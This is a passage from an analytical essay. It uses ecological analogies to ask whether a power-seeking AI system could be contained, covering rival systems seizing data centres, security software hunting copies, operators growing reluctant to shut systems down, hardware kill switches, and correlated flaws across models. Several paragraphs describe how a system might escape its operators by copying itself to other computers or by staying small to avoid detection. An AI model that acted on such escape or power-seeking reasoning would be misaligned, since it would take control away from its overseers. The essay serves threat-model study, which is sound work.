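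Members of a winning bloc have a further reason for caution, because their partners could turn on them. If 51 of 100 equal economies outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later outgrow the other 25. Fear of being next keeps members of a junta from joining a purge, and it might also restrain a bloc of countries. But a single AI system that controlled the leading economy would have no partners to fear.

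Rivals also have little reason to fight at any particular moment when they are being outgrown, since no army crosses a border. Europe's leading sea powers grew rich in a similar way and met fewer coalitions than its land powers did. But the slow start would give rivals several years to notice new power stations, chip plants and robot factories, which are much harder to hide than software improvements.

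### What would prey on an AI system

An expanding AI system might also attract enemies that grow by attacking it, just as the most common bacteria in the sea attract viruses that multiply by infecting them. Rival AI systems could seize its chips, security software could find and delete its copies, and people could switch it off, though only some of these attackers would gain anything from the attack.

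A rival has much to gain from capturing a data centre, because one captured intact keeps almost all of its value. In the Lotka–Volterra example, by contrast, a predator had to catch ten prey to produce one young. This makes an attack tempting, but it also makes the comparison with predators misleading. A virus that kills the most common strain of bacteria can't take over that strain's niche, whereas an AI system that takes the leader's chips becomes the new leader. If three systems hold 50%, 30% and 20% of the chips and the second captures the first's, it ends up with 80%.

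A rival that steals computing power can use anyone's chips, so it has no particular reason to attack the strongest system. Biological enemies, by contrast, hold back a dominant organism because they specialise in attacking it. The weakest system's chips may be easier to seize. If the leader seizes them, its share of computing power rises from 50% to 70%, and the fighting has made power more concentrated.

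Security software specialises better, because it can look for copies of one particular system. It already has some use, since several developers disclosed in 2026 that their models had entered outside organisations' real systems. But searching for intruders uses computing power, which the software's owner has to pay for. Suppose a company earns $1,000 for each intruder it removes, and each copy of its software costs $100 a day to run and finds 0.1% of the intruders each day. With 200 intruders, a copy earns $200 a day, so the company runs more copies. With 50 intruders, a copy earns $50 a day, so the company shuts some down. The number of intruders settles at about 100, where a copy earns what it costs to run, just as the prey settled at 200.

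A fee for each capture would therefore limit the intruders without eliminating them. A fixed budget works better when intruders are rare because it maintains the defenses between intrusions, much as the body keeps immune cells alive between infections. But software that is good at entering computers and removing other programs would itself be well placed to expand. Australia had a similar problem with cane toads, which it imported in 1935 to eat the beetles in its sugar cane. The toads did little to the beetles and spread across much of the country.

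When people switch off an AI system, the company usually loses revenue and its customers lose a service. Suppose that stopping a small system for a day costs $1 million, and its operators see a 1% chance that this will prevent $1 billion of harm. The expected benefit is $10 million, so they should stop it. If the system later runs payments and hospital records, stopping it for a day might cost $100 million, and the same chance of preventing the same harm would no longer justify it. The possible harm may grow as well, but operators may still hesitate because only the cost of stopping is certain. People may therefore become more reluctant to stop an AI system as it spreads, unlike predators, which take more from a species as it becomes common.

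Better hardware could make it easier to stop an AI system. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that checks how people use the chip. The second processor could block the chip if it didn't receive an update every three months, say, and a group of countries could share control of the rules. People could then stop a system just by withholding an update. Petrie and colleagues think some version is feasible but expect early ones to be less secure, and the chips already in data centres lack this hardware. The people in charge could also keep sending updates to avoid losing revenue.

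A system might escape its operators by copying itself to computers elsewhere, just as a plant carried across an ocean can escape its diseases. The shortage of chips would help contain it, because each copy of a large model needs several expensive chips, and in a shortage their owner is likely to notice that someone else is using them. Small models would be much harder to detect, though less capable.

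### Copies as a field of identical crops

In 1970 a fungus destroyed about 15% of the American maize crop. The hybrids had different names and breeders, but most of them shared an inherited trait that made hybrid seed cheaper to produce. The trait also made the plants vulnerable to one strain of the fungus, so that strain could infect nearly every field.

Copies of an AI system have the same problem to a greater degree. Suppose an attack has a 1% chance of working against any given system. Against 100 systems whose weaknesses are unrelated, it will disable one on average and has practically no chance of disabling them all. Against 100 identical copies, the average loss is still one, but the attack has a 1% chance of disabling all of them and a 99% chance of disabling none.

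Models from different companies also share more weaknesses than their separate origins suggest. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared over 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both got an answer wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each question had three wrong options and the models picked among them at random, they would agree a third of the time. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others and would mislead people too, but the larger and more accurate models made especially similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

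Closely related models can even pass on traits through data that shows no visible sign of them. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), researchers gave one model a liking for owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers also came to like owls, but generally only if both had started from the same base model. Traits spread this way only when one model trains on another's output, not between systems that are already running. Even so, they would spread more easily among AI systems that share a base model than among varied ones. Identical systems may also struggle to diverge on purpose, since copies of some models did poorly in games that required them to make different choices.

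A flaw shared by every copy would limit an AI system that relied on copies of itself, provided its opponents found the flaw before the system did. But defenders have the same problem. If most banks, power companies and security firms use a few closely related models to protect themselves, an attacker that learns to fool one may be able to fool nearly all of them.

### Whether defenders can repair flaws fast enough

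Australia's rabbits took years to evolve resistance to myxomatosis, but a programmer can sometimes fix a software flaw in an afternoon and send the fix to every copy overnight. Uniformity then becomes an advantage, because the same fix works on every copy. However, the system that delivers fixes is itself a weak point. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

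Repairing a language model is also less precise than repairing ordinary software. A programmer can often find the faulty line and change it, but the cause of a model's mistake may be spread over billions of weights. Developers can train the model to resist one form of an attack and find that another form still works. The reply is therefore strongest for the software around AI systems.

Even there, repair depends on who has to do it. According to a November 2026 article in Clubic, a French technology publication, people had recorded more than 100,000 software flaws so far that year, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Attackers have exploited about 1.4% of the flaws, the same share as before, so the number of flaws attackers exploited has also doubled, to about 1,400 in 2026.

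Large companies have so far managed to fix large numbers of software flaws. Krebs on Security reported that Microsoft fixed over 1,400 in October 2026 alone, more than in any earlier full year. Open-source software, which often depends on a few volunteers, is in a worse position. According to Infosecurity Magazine, VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI and counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. Only about 4% of the total was marked as fixed, though some of the reports may have been recent.

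An attacker can use a software flaw as soon as they find it, but a defender has to write a fix, test it and get every user to install it. Publishing the fix can also help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw and use it against anyone who hasn't updated. In the short run, AI that finds flaws faster than people can fix them probably favours attackers, especially when the targets are small organisations or old equipment.

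Defenders may do better over a longer period, because each flaw they repair is gone from every updated computer. They can also rule out whole classes of flaws. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Verifying a single operating system kernel, seL4, had previously taken 20 person-years. But a proof covers only the property someone thought to state, and it doesn't stop an attacker from tricking an employee into handing over a password.

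If defence were easier than attack, that might not contain a power-seeking AI system. The system would find it hard to seize other people's data centres, so it would have to buy or build its own, which would take time. But rivals would also find it hard to seize whatever the system already had. If attack were easier, the leading system's chips would be as exposed as anyone's, and whichever system attacked first might capture them.
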